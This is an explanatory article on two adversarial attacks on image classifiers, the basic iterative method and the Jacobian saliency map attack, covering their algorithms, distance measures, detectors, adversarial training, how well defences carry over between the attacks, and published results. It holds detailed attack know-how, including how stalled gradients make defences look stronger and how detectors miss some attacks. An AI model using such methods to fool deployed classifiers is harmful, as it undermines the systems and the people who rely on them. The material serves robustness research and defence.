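# The basic iterative method and the Jacobian saliency map attack, and how far a defence against one works against the other

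## What an adversarial example is and how its size is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it, though a person would still label it correctly. In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), an image classifier labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with high confidence after the researchers added a pattern too faint to notice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts attacks on spam filters from 2004 among the early cases and dates the first gradient-based attacks on neural networks to 2013.

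The basic iterative method (BIM) and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) are two methods for making adversarial examples. BIM changes every pixel of an image slightly, while JSMA changes a few pixels a great deal. Researchers have used both to test defences, which raises the question of whether a defence that stops one also stops the other.

### From pixels to scores, and back

To a classifier, a grey-scale image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The classifier turns that list into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. A last step, the softmax, converts them to probabilities that sum to one:

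softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax outputs are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the predicted label is the first class. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the first class is correct, the loss is −log(0.665), or about 0.41, and it would rise as that probability fell.

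Training uses derivatives of the loss with respect to the classifier's weights to adjust them and lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes derivatives with respect to the pixels instead. BIM differentiates the loss, while JSMA differentiates the classifier's outputs.

BIM uses the gradient of the loss, which has one entry per pixel, giving how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. JSMA uses the Jacobian, which has one entry for each combination of pixel and class, giving how fast that class's output rises as that pixel gets brighter. For a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit, with ten possible labels, the gradient has 784 entries and the Jacobian has 7,840. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced JSMA in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They call the Jacobian the forward derivative and stress that they differentiate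 the network itself, not its cost function.

The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, one for each class. With cross-entropy, each class's weight is its softmax output, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. In the example above, the weights are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. Take a pixel that, per unit of brightness, raises the first logit by 1 and the second by 2 and lowers the third by 1. Its gradient entry is −0.335 + 0.490 − 0.090, or about 0.065. Another pixel might have no effect on the first two logits and raise the third by 0.72, which also gives an entry of about 0.065. An attacker who wants the image labelled as the second class should brighten the first pixel and ignore the other, but can't tell the two apart from this gradient.

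The choice between differentiating the logits and the softmax outputs also matters. If a classifier is so confident that a softmax output equals 1, the gradient is zero and the attack cannot progress. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) describes this problem and the usual remedy, which is to use the logits. Papernot and colleagues used logits for JSMA because the softmax step produces extreme derivative values, but later switched to softmax outputs when testing one defence. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) calls the two versions JSMA-Z (logits) and JSMA-F (softmax). A stalled attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) identifies four defended classifiers, selected partly for their unusual logits, whose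 measured robustness differed by more than 7% between a standard attack on the cross-entropy loss and stronger attacks.

### Three sizes for one change

It is hard to compute whether a person would still label an altered image correctly, so researchers measure its distance from the original instead. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) lists the three distances in use. The L0 size is the number of pixels changed. The L2 size is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any one pixel.

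Take a four-pixel image with values (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8) and alter it to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4). The change is (0, +0.3, 0, −0.4). Two pixels moved, so L0 is 2. The squares are 0.09 and 0.16, which sum to 0.25, so L2 is 0.5. The largest single move is 0.4, and that is the L-infinity size. Two other changes to the same image have exactly the same L2 size and look nothing like it:

| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
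| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, +0.3, 0, −0.4) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (+0.25, +0.25, −0.25, −0.25) | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (0, +0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The middle row is the sort of change BIM makes, and the bottom row is the sort JSMA makes. BIM limits L-infinity but not L0, while JSMA keeps L0 low and doesn't limit L-infinity. So "equally large" has no obvious meaning across the two attacks, and a defence that assumes small L-infinity changes relies on an assumption that holds for BIM but not for JSMA.

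Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L-infinity limit by pointing out that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. But small changes add up across many inputs. In a linear classifier with n input values and weights of average magnitude m, moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n. If m is 0.1, a change with an L-infinity size of 0.01 raises the score by about 0.8 for a 784-pixel digit and by about 268 for a colour photograph with 268,203 input values.

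Published sizes are not directly comparable when papers use different pixel scales or count colour pixels differently. A limit of 0.1 on a 0–1 scale is 25.5 on the 0–255 scale that some papers use. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once however many of its three channels change, whereas Papernot and colleagues count each changed channel in their original JSMA, so changing all three channels of one pixel can have an L0 size of 1 or 3.

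Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance matches human perception perfectly. Papernot and colleagues tested perception directly by showing handwritten digits to 349 participants recruited online. Participants identified 95.3% of unaltered images correctly. They were right about 90% of the time when JSMA had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784), and 71% of the time when it had changed more. Most digit images with a hundred pixels altered by JSMA therefore still count as adversarial examples, though they are visibly speckled.

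### What the attacker knows and wants

Both BIM and JSMA need derivatives, which an attacker can compute only with the classifier's architecture and weights. This is called white-box access. NIST's definition also includes the training data, but JSMA doesn't need it. White-box access is a strong assumption, but NIST justifies it as a way to test how a system performs in the worst case.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that the two are equivalent when there are two classes. With ten classes the distinction can matter a lot, and so can the choice of target. Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest. JSMA is targeted by design, while BIM has targeted and untargeted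 versions.

BIM descends from a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, J the loss and ∇ₓJ the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, according to its sign. If the gradient for the four-pixel image were (0.9, −0.02, 0.4, −1.3) and ε were 0.1, the new image would be (0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7). The second pixel barely affects the loss, but it moves as far as the fourth, which affects the loss most. If the loss is locally linear, this step increases it as much as any change within the L-infinity limit can. The step also changes nearly every pixel.

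The plus sign makes this an untargeted attack, since the step increases the loss on the correct label. Carlini and Wagner use a minus sign because their version computes the loss on the target label, and the attacker wants that loss to be low. FGSM is crude, but it fooled classifiers of the time. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, an undefended neural network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images. BIM repeats the step in smaller increments and caps the total change.

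### Detectors and adversarial training

Papernot and colleagues divided possible defences into two kinds. A detector is a separate test that flags adversarial inputs and leaves the classifier unchanged. Adversarial training changes the classifier by training it on attacked inputs with their correct labels.

"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" also sketches a detector. In its digit experiments, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher for JSMA images than for clean ones, as one would expect, since JSMA leaves bright specks on a dark background. The paper adds that there is no reason in advance to expect this to work reliably in other settings. The detector illustrates the wider problem, because it separates one attack's images from clean ones perfectly on one dataset, with no argument that it would do so for any other attack.

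In an equally early example of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network with equal weight on ordinary digits and FGSM versions of them, regenerating the FGSM versions as the network changed. Error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, so the protection came from the direction of the attack's changes rather than their size. The test used the same attack as the training, so it doesn't show how well the network would resist a different one. NIST now lists three classes of defence that have held up, which are adversarial training and two that come with mathematical guarantees; detectors are not included. It notes that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy on clean images.

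### Scoring a detector

Most detectors output a score and flag an image when the score passes a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of clean images that the detector flags. (Yuan and colleagues use "false positive" differently, for a type of attack.) Accuracy is the share of all images, clean and adversarial, that the detector labels correctly.

Researchers often test detectors on a set of images that is half clean and half adversarial. A detector that flags every image is right about only the adversarial half, so its accuracy is 0.5. Flagging nothing also gives 0.5, as does random guessing on average, so an accuracy of 0.6 is poor. A good detector might catch 90% of adversarial images with a false-positive rate of 5%, for an accuracy of 0.925. Even this detector can disappoint in use, because if one image in a thousand is adversarial, it raises about fifty false alarms for each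 adversarial image.

ROC-AUC measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of adversarial images caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies over its full range, and the AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores above a random clean one. Suppose two clean images score 0.1 and 0.4, and two adversarial images score 0.3 and 0.9. The adversarial image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score adversarial images lower than clean ones, which can happen when the attack differs from the one the detector was designed for.

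### What "tuned to one attack" can mean

A defence can depend on a particular attack in three ways. Researchers may train a detector on clean images and examples of the attack, and the detector can then rely on any feature that happens to separate the two groups. They may instead choose a statistic without using attack images, and use the attack only to set the threshold. Or they may train the classifier itself against the attack.

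A detector can miss an attack because its threshold is in the wrong place or because it relies on a feature the attack doesn't produce. Suppose every clean image scores below 1 on some statistic, every BIM image above 5 and every JSMA image exactly 2. With the threshold at 3, the detector catches all the BIM images and none of the JSMA ones, so its accuracy on a test set of half clean and half JSMA images is 0.5. Its ROC-AUC on JSMA is still 1, because every JSMA image scores higher than every clean one. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would fix this detector. If a trained detector relies on a feature that JSMA images lack, no threshold will help.

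Cross-attack transfer is how well a defence built with examples from one attack works against another. The term is easily confused with "transferability", which in this field usually means that an adversarial example made for one model also fools a second model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines transferability this way.

A defence can transfer partially from one attack to another. For example, suppose a detector trained on BIM images has a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on BIM (the figures here are invented). A score of 0.98 on JSMA would be full transfer, and 0.50, which is chance, would be none. A score of 0.80 would keep 0.30 of the detector's 0.48 advantage over chance, or about five-eighths. That score should also be compared with the score of a detector of the same design trained directly on JSMA. If the JSMA-trained detector reaches 0.99,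 the BIM-trained one performs much worse than the design allows. If it reaches only 0.82, JSMA is hard to detect with that design, and almost all of the achievable performance transferred.

For adversarial training, the floor is the accuracy of an undefended classifier under the same attack at the same strength, not 0.5. If training against BIM raises accuracy from 0.05 to 0.75 under BIM and from 0.05 to 0.25 under JSMA, the gains are 0.70 and 0.20, so some protection has carried over. Transfer may not be symmetric. A defence built on JSMA images might stop BIM while one built on BIM images fails to stop JSMA, so each direction needs its own test.

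## How the basic iterative method works

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced BIM, though the paper is mainly about whether adversarial examples still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. BIM replaces FGSM's single step of size ε with many smaller ones. It recomputes the gradient before each step and clips the result so that no pixel ends up more than ε from its original value.

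### The algorithm

Kurakin and colleagues use pixel values from 0 to 255. The attack starts at the original image X and repeats one update:

X₀ = X

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip{Xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(Xₙ, y))}

Here y is the correct label and α is the step size. The clipping treats each pixel separately:

Clip{X′} = min(255, X + ε, max(0, X − ε, X′))

With ε at 8, a pixel that began at 3 must stay between 0 and 11, and one that began at 250 must stay between 242 and 255. The method measures these limits from the original image rather than from the previous step, so no pixel can change by more than ε in total, however long the attack runs.

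In their experiments, Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, a rule they describe as a heuristic. This gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. Where the formula gives a fraction, as it does for ε = 2, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) rounds it down. A pixel needs ε steps of size 1 to reach its limit, and the rule allows that many plus a few more without making the experiments too slow. Each step needs its own gradient, so at ε = 16 BIM takes about twenty times as much computation as FGSM.

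### Why each step uses the sign of the gradient

Close to the current image, the loss behaves roughly like a linear function. If g is the gradient and δ is the change to the image, then

J(X + δ) ≈ J(X) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

An L-infinity limit of α lets each δᵢ vary between −α and +α independently of the others, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ reaches its maximum, α|gᵢ|, when pixel i moves by α in the direction of gᵢ's sign. The best step is therefore α · sign(g), which raises the loss by α times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

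For a gradient of (0.9, −0.02, 0.4, −1.3) and a limit of 0.1, that gain is 0.262. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry is also 0.1, gains only about 0.205, because three of the four pixels change by less than the limit allows. The proportional step would be better under an L2 limit, which restricts the combined size of the changes rather than each change separately.

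In logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, the argument holds exactly for a step of any size. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a single sign step with ε = 0.25 (on a 0–1 scale) raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

The loss of a deep network curves, so a long step can overshoot. Suppose that changing two pixels by u and v raises the loss by 0.1u + 0.14v − 0.02v². Both derivatives are positive at the start, so FGSM with ε = 8 adds 8 to both pixels and raises the loss by 0.64. BIM with the same ε, α = 1 and ten steps also starts by increasing both pixels. But the derivative with respect to v is 0.14 − 0.04v, which turns negative once v passes 3.5, so v climbs to 4 and then alternates between 3 and 4. Meanwhile, u reaches 8 after eight steps, and clipping holds it there for the last two. BIM raises the loss by 1.04, close to the maximum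 of 1.045 possible within the limit. The second pixel finishes well inside its limit, which also happens in practice. Kurakin and colleagues observed that their iterative attacks did not always end on the border of the allowed region.

### Aiming at a chosen class

The update above is untargeted. ImageNet, the large photograph collection that Kurakin and colleagues used, has many closely related categories, so such an attack may do no more than swap one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore added a targeted version, the iterative least-likely-class method. It picks the class to which the classifier gives the lowest probability on the clean image, y_LL, and lowers the loss on that class:

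Xₙ₊₁ = Clip{Xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(Xₙ, y_LL))}

The minus sign and the label are the only changes. A successful attack now produces a mistake such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane. Any other class could be the target.

### The ImageNet test

Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM, BIM and the least-likely-class method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, against the pre-trained image classifier Inception v3, with ε from 2 to 128. FGSM halved top-1 accuracy (the share of images where the classifier's first choice was correct) even at the smallest ε. Accuracy then stayed roughly level until ε = 32 and slowly fell to almost zero at 128, where people couldn't recognise the images either. BIM did better than FGSM for ε below 48 but stopped improving after that. The least-likely-class method made the classifier mislabel most images even at a fairly small ε.

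The same researchers give exact figures for another Inception v3 in a companion paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). That network labelled 78.3% of clean images correctly. FGSM left its accuracy at roughly 31% to 37% for ε from 2 to 32, and the iterative attacks had these results:

| ε (0–255 scale) | Top-1 accuracy under BIM | Top-1 accuracy under the least-likely-class method |
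| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 31.4% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 25.9% | 0.7% |

Increasing ε eightfold lowered the classifier's accuracy under BIM by less than six percentage points. The least-likely-class method fooled the same classifier on nearly every image within the same limit and with the same number of steps, so the classifier's robustness doesn't explain BIM's small gain. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the classifier's five best guesses, gives a possible clue to the cause. At ε = 16, it was 28.8% under BIM, barely above top-1 accuracy, so BIM almost always either pushed the correct label out of the top five or left it in first place.

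An overconfident classifier could produce that pattern because its gradient is zero, which leaves untargeted BIM unable to change the input. The least-likely class starts with a probability near zero, so the loss on it still has a usable gradient. Whatever the cause, a classifier that withstands untargeted BIM may still be easy to fool with changes of the same size.

### Printing and photographing the images

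For the physical test, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the printouts with a phone in ordinary indoor light, cropped the photos automatically and classified them again. They did not adapt the attacks to the camera. They used 102 images for each combination of attack and ε. One version of the test used a random sample of images, and the other used only images that the classifier labelled correctly when clean and wrongly, with a probability of at least 0.8, after the attack.

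They measured the damage with a destruction rate. Among images that the classifier got right when clean and wrong when adversarial, it is the share that the classifier gets right again after the transformation:

| Attack | ε | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, pre-selected images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 16 | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | 16 | 72.2% | 87.5% |
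| FGSM | 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| BIM | 2 | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| Least-likely class | 2 | 82.1% | 93.1% |

Photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. On random images at ε = 16, accuracy on the digital files was 1.0% for the least-likely-class method, 28.4% for BIM and 36.3% for FGSM. On the photographs, it was 60.0%, 49.0% and 36.4% respectively. These gaps are much larger than the few points that chance could explain with about a hundred images per condition. In the test on pre-selected images at ε = 2, the least-likely-class attack no longer lowered accuracy after photography, with the classifier scoring 93.1% on photographs of the attacked images and 92.2% on photographs of the clean ones.

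Kurakin and colleagues explain this by the kind of change each attack makes. FGSM changes almost every pixel by the full ε. An iterative attack adjusts pixels in relation to one another over many gradients, and its effect depends on exact combinations of values that a printer and a camera don't reproduce. The results for the pre-selected images support this explanation. Picking the most confident errors helped the attacker with FGSM, as one would expect. With BIM, those errors were more fragile than average, presumably because reaching high confidence took more fine adjustment.

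A further test on 1,000 images gave a similar result. Changing brightness or contrast, which shifts all the pixels together, destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples at ε = 16. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression, which disturb the fine pattern, destroyed up to 80–90% of the examples from iterative methods.

BIM's images also depend on the network they were made to fool. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, a second Inception v3, trained from a different random starting point, mislabelled 56% of the FGSM images that had fooled the first one at ε = 16, compared with 46% of the BIM images and 13% of the least-likely-class images. The paper suggests that iterative methods overfit to the weights of the network they attack.

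### Two stopping rules: BIM-A and BIM-B

The original method runs for a fixed number of steps, even if it fools the classifier sooner. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) split the attack into two versions. BIM-A stops as soon as the classifier mislabels the image. BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps, well past the point where the average image is misclassified.

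In Feinman and colleagues' tests, BIM-A and BIM-B fooled the classifier equally often, but BIM-B changed the images much more. Under either version, accuracy fell to 0% on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and to 0.57% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The average L2 size of the changes was 2.62 for BIM-A and 5.37 for BIM-B on MNIST, 0.48 and 2.14 on CIFAR-10, and 0.83 and 6.56 on SVHN. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an L2 size of 0.48 means a typical change of about 2 levels out of 255 per value, and 2.14 means about 10.

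A BIM-A image therefore sits just across the boundary between two classes, while a BIM-B image lies deep inside the wrong class, and this affects how easily a detector catches each one. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) describes BIM-B as usually stronger but says it needs more computation. The stopping rule is therefore important information when a paper reports a result on "BIM".

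### Projected gradient descent and random starts

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a general method for optimising a function within a limited region. It takes a gradient step and, if the step leaves the region, moves to the nearest point inside it. When the region is an L-infinity limit around an image, clipping each pixel gives that nearest point. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) therefore describes repeated FGSM as essentially PGD on the negative of the loss.

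In practice, BIM and PGD differ in their starting point. BIM starts at the original image, whereas Mądry and colleagues start PGD at a random point within the limit and may repeat the attack from several such points. The software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements BIM as L-infinity PGD without the random start. Usage varies, so an attack that a paper calls "PGD" may also start at the original image.

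Any method that follows gradients uphill may end on a low peak and miss a higher one elsewhere, and random starts address this weakness. To see how much it matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. The runs ended at many points far apart from one another, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that an attack using only gradients is unlikely to find much better adversarial examples than PGD, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. The conjecture covers attacks within the same limit as PGD, whereas an attack like JSMA searches a different region because it may change a pixel by any amount.

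More steps and more starts still make the attack somewhat stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples with an ε of 8. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps of size 2, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Their MNIST network, with an ε of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, had an accuracy of 93.2% against 40 steps from one start and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starts.

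### What evaluations use now

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two faults that PGD inherits from BIM. A fixed step size that works on one classifier may fail on another, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can vanish. The paper's Auto-PGD attack starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far.

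They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with their difference-of-logits ratio. For a correctly labelled image, this is minus the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give −0.5, and so do logits of 200, 100 and 0, although the second set would stall an attack on the cross-entropy loss. Across 43 defended classifiers, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best-performing fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and 48.53% under Auto-PGD with the new loss. On average, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size.

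AutoAttack combines both versions of Auto-PGD with FAB, which uses gradients, and Square Attack, which needs only the classifier's outputs. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers the drop was more than 10%.

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 use PGD and AutoAttack where earlier ones used BIM. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) is typical in using PGD, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, and AutoAttack, all under an L-infinity limit. Some evaluations still use attacks that need less computation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a large comparison of image classifiers, used mainly FGSM and PGD, with AutoAttack as a check. It also cites a criticism that AutoAttack alters images enough to make them easy to detect. AutoAttack needs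 a lot of computation to test a million images, so *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) proposes a single PGD-type attack with a different loss, based on the gap between softmax probabilities.

AutoAttack also determines the ranking on RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended classifiers. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object to ranking at a single ε. When they varied the L-infinity limit for ten ImageNet classifiers, each one's rank changed by at least two places. Their alternative combines attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each image, and under L-infinity it matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defences. They add that existing benchmarks don't test changes to a small number of pixels, so a high rank on RobustBench is no evidence of resistance to JSMA.

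## How the Jacobian saliency map attack works

JSMA starts from an image, a wrong class t the attacker has chosen, and a limit on how many pixels may change. It scores the pixels by how much changing them would favour class t, changes the highest-scoring ones by a fixed amount θ, and repeats until the classifier outputs t. Papernot and colleagues set θ to 1 on a 0–1 scale, so a chosen pixel becomes fully white in one step.

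### The saliency map

The scores come from the Jacobian. To compute it, Papernot and colleagues differentiate the first hidden layer with respect to the pixels, then apply the chain rule layer by layer until they reach the outputs. This works for any network that has no loops and uses differentiable activation functions.

Write F_j for the classifier's output for class j and xᵢ for pixel i. Two numbers summarise what brightening that pixel would do:

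aᵢ = ∂F_t/∂xᵢ

bᵢ = the sum of ∂F_j/∂xᵢ over every class j except t

The saliency map then gives each pixel a score:

S(x, t)[i] = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0

S(x, t)[i] = aᵢ · |bᵢ| otherwise

The condition on aᵢ excludes any pixel that would lower the target class's output if brightened, and the condition on bᵢ excludes any that would raise the combined output of the other classes. Because the score is a product, a pixel with a moderate effect on both outputs can score higher than one with a large effect on one and a small effect on the other. For example, a pixel with derivatives of 2.5 and −2.5 scores 6.25, while one with 4 and −1 scores 4. A matching map for darkening pixels reverses both inequalities and scores the remaining pixels by |aᵢ| · bᵢ.

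Since bᵢ is a plain sum, opposite effects on different classes cancel out. The pixel in the earlier example raises the first two logits by 1 and 2 and lowers the third by 1. If the second class is the target, aᵢ is 2 and bᵢ is 1 − 1 = 0, so the pixel's score is zero, even though brightening it would help the attacker.

### The loop

The version that Papernot and colleagues used on handwritten digits changes two pixels per round:

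1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still in the search and pick the best pair.
3. Change both pixels by θ, and drop from the search any pixel that has reached 0 or 1.
4. Stop if the classifier outputs t, if the number of rounds has reached the cap, or if the search is empty. Otherwise, go back to the first step.

The cap comes from the maximum distortion Υ, the largest percentage of pixels the attacker is willing to change:

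maximum rounds = ⌊784 · Υ / (2 · 100)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With Υ at 14.5, the setting in the main experiments, the attack can run for up to 56 rounds and change up to 112 of the 784 pixels.

When θ is 1, every chosen pixel saturates immediately and leaves the search, so JSMA never revises a choice. Papernot and colleagues call this a best-first search without backtracking. They tried smaller steps, but the attack then had to change more pixels. A derivative describes only very small changes, and a step of 1 can cross a pixel's whole range, so the Jacobian serves to rank pixels rather than to predict what the step will do. Recomputing it every round limits the resulting errors. The attack stops as soon as the model assigns the image to the target class, which leaves its images just past the decision boundary, as with BIM-A.

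### Why JSMA picks pixels in pairs

Few single pixels satisfy both conditions. Papernot and colleagues give an example with two pixels. The first has a target derivative of 5, but it fails because its derivatives for the other classes sum to 0.1, slightly above zero. The second has a target derivative of −0.5 and a sum of −6, and it fails because it would slightly lower the target's output. Together, the two pixels have a target derivative of 4.5 and a sum of −5.9, so the pair satisfies both conditions and scores 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

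Larger groups would allow still more compensation, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Even with pairs, this limits JSMA mainly to small images. A 784-pixel digit has 784 × 783 / 2, or about 307,000 pairs, which a computer can score easily. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values and about 11.3 billion pairs, which the attack has to score again every round. Storing one four-byte score per pair would take about 45 gigabytes.

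### Logits or softmax outputs

Softmax outputs always sum to one, so for any pixel the derivatives of all the classes sum to zero. That makes bᵢ equal to −aᵢ. The two conditions become the same condition, and the score of any pixel that passes is

S(x, t)[i] = aᵢ²

The best pixel is then the one that raises the target's probability fastest. A pair scores (a_p + a_q)², so the best pair consists of the two pixels with the largest derivatives, and sorting 784 numbers could replace comparing 307,000 pairs. The argument for using pairs also no longer applies, because a pixel with a target derivative of 5 must have derivatives that sum to −5 for the other classes.

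Logits have no fixed sum, so the target's logit can rise without the others falling. Papernot and colleagues, who used logits, give this as the reason for imposing both conditions. The two versions of JSMA can therefore choose quite different pixels.

Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, compared the softmax and logit versions of JSMA on classifiers without a defence. For each image, they counted only the target class that JSMA reached in the fewest rounds. Both versions succeeded on every image. The softmax version changed an average of 17.9 pixels on MNIST and 15.5 on CIFAR-10, while the logit version changed 52.0 and 42.2. Unlike the softmax version, however, the logit version still works against defensive distillation, a training method that makes softmax gradients almost vanish.

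### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets of MNIST. They ran the attack on every image with each of the nine wrong digits as the target, for a total of 270,000 attempts, and it reached the target in 97.10% of them. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784, and each took less than a second. Raising the cap on changed pixels above 14.5% barely improved the success rate.

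Darkening pixels worked less well. In 9,000 attempts, it succeeded 64.7% of the time, changing 3.62% of the pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing bright pixels leaves the network with less information.

Success also depended on the source and target digits. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to push into another class, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Presumably 1 and 7 are hard targets because they have few strokes, and an attack that only brightens pixels can't erase the strokes already there. Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attack and found that the pairs differed mainly in how hard it was to move the image out of its original class. After that, reaching the target took a similar number of pixels for all the pairs. They connect this difference to the network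 being more confident in some digits than in others.

They also defined an "adversarial distance" to predict the difficulty of an attack without running it. It is 1 minus the share of entries in the first saliency map that are above zero. A value near 1 means that the attacker has few useful moves. Averaged over 1,000 images, it ranked digit pairs by difficulty in roughly the same order as the attack itself.

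In another test, the attack started from a completely black image, once for each target digit. The pixels it switched on formed recognisable shapes for 0, 2, 3 and 5. For the other digits, they formed no recognisable shape, but the network still classified the image as the target digit.

The 97.10% figure depends on the network as well as the attack. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) ran JSMA with the same cap on a network of the same basic design, and its success rate on the test images was 87.34%. They attribute the lower rate to their network's better training. When they attacked a less accurate version of the network, the rate rose to 96.7%.

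### Variants that fix parts of the attack

JSMA requires the attacker to choose a target class and whether to brighten or darken pixels. Wiyatno and Xu's non-targeted version removes the first choice by picking pixels that lower the output of the correct class. Their Maximal JSMA removes both choices. In each round, it scores every pair of pixels for every class and in both directions, then applies the best combination. It records past changes so that it doesn't undo them, and stops once the image receives any wrong label.

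With softmax outputs and no defence, Maximal JSMA changed fewer pixels than the original JSMA on MNIST (14.1 against 17.9) but more on CIFAR-10 (19.1 against 15.5). This comparison favours the original, which tried every target and kept the best one for each image, whereas Maximal JSMA needs only one run. With logits, Maximal JSMA changed far fewer pixels on both datasets (15.3 against 52.0 on MNIST and 25.7 against 42.2 on CIFAR-10). Most of that improvement comes from dropping the target, since the plain non-targeted version changed only 20.0 pixels on MNIST and 22.6 on CIFAR-10.

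Wiyatno and Xu also tried smaller steps, with a BIM-style limit on how much any one pixel could change. On MNIST, with θ at 0.1 and a limit of 0.5, Maximal JSMA changed 31.5 pixels instead of 14.9, but the average L2 size fell from 3.04 to 1.71. Its success rate fell from 100% to 98.2%. An attacker can therefore reduce the L2 size by changing more pixels, so JSMA images don't always have just a few pixels at full white.

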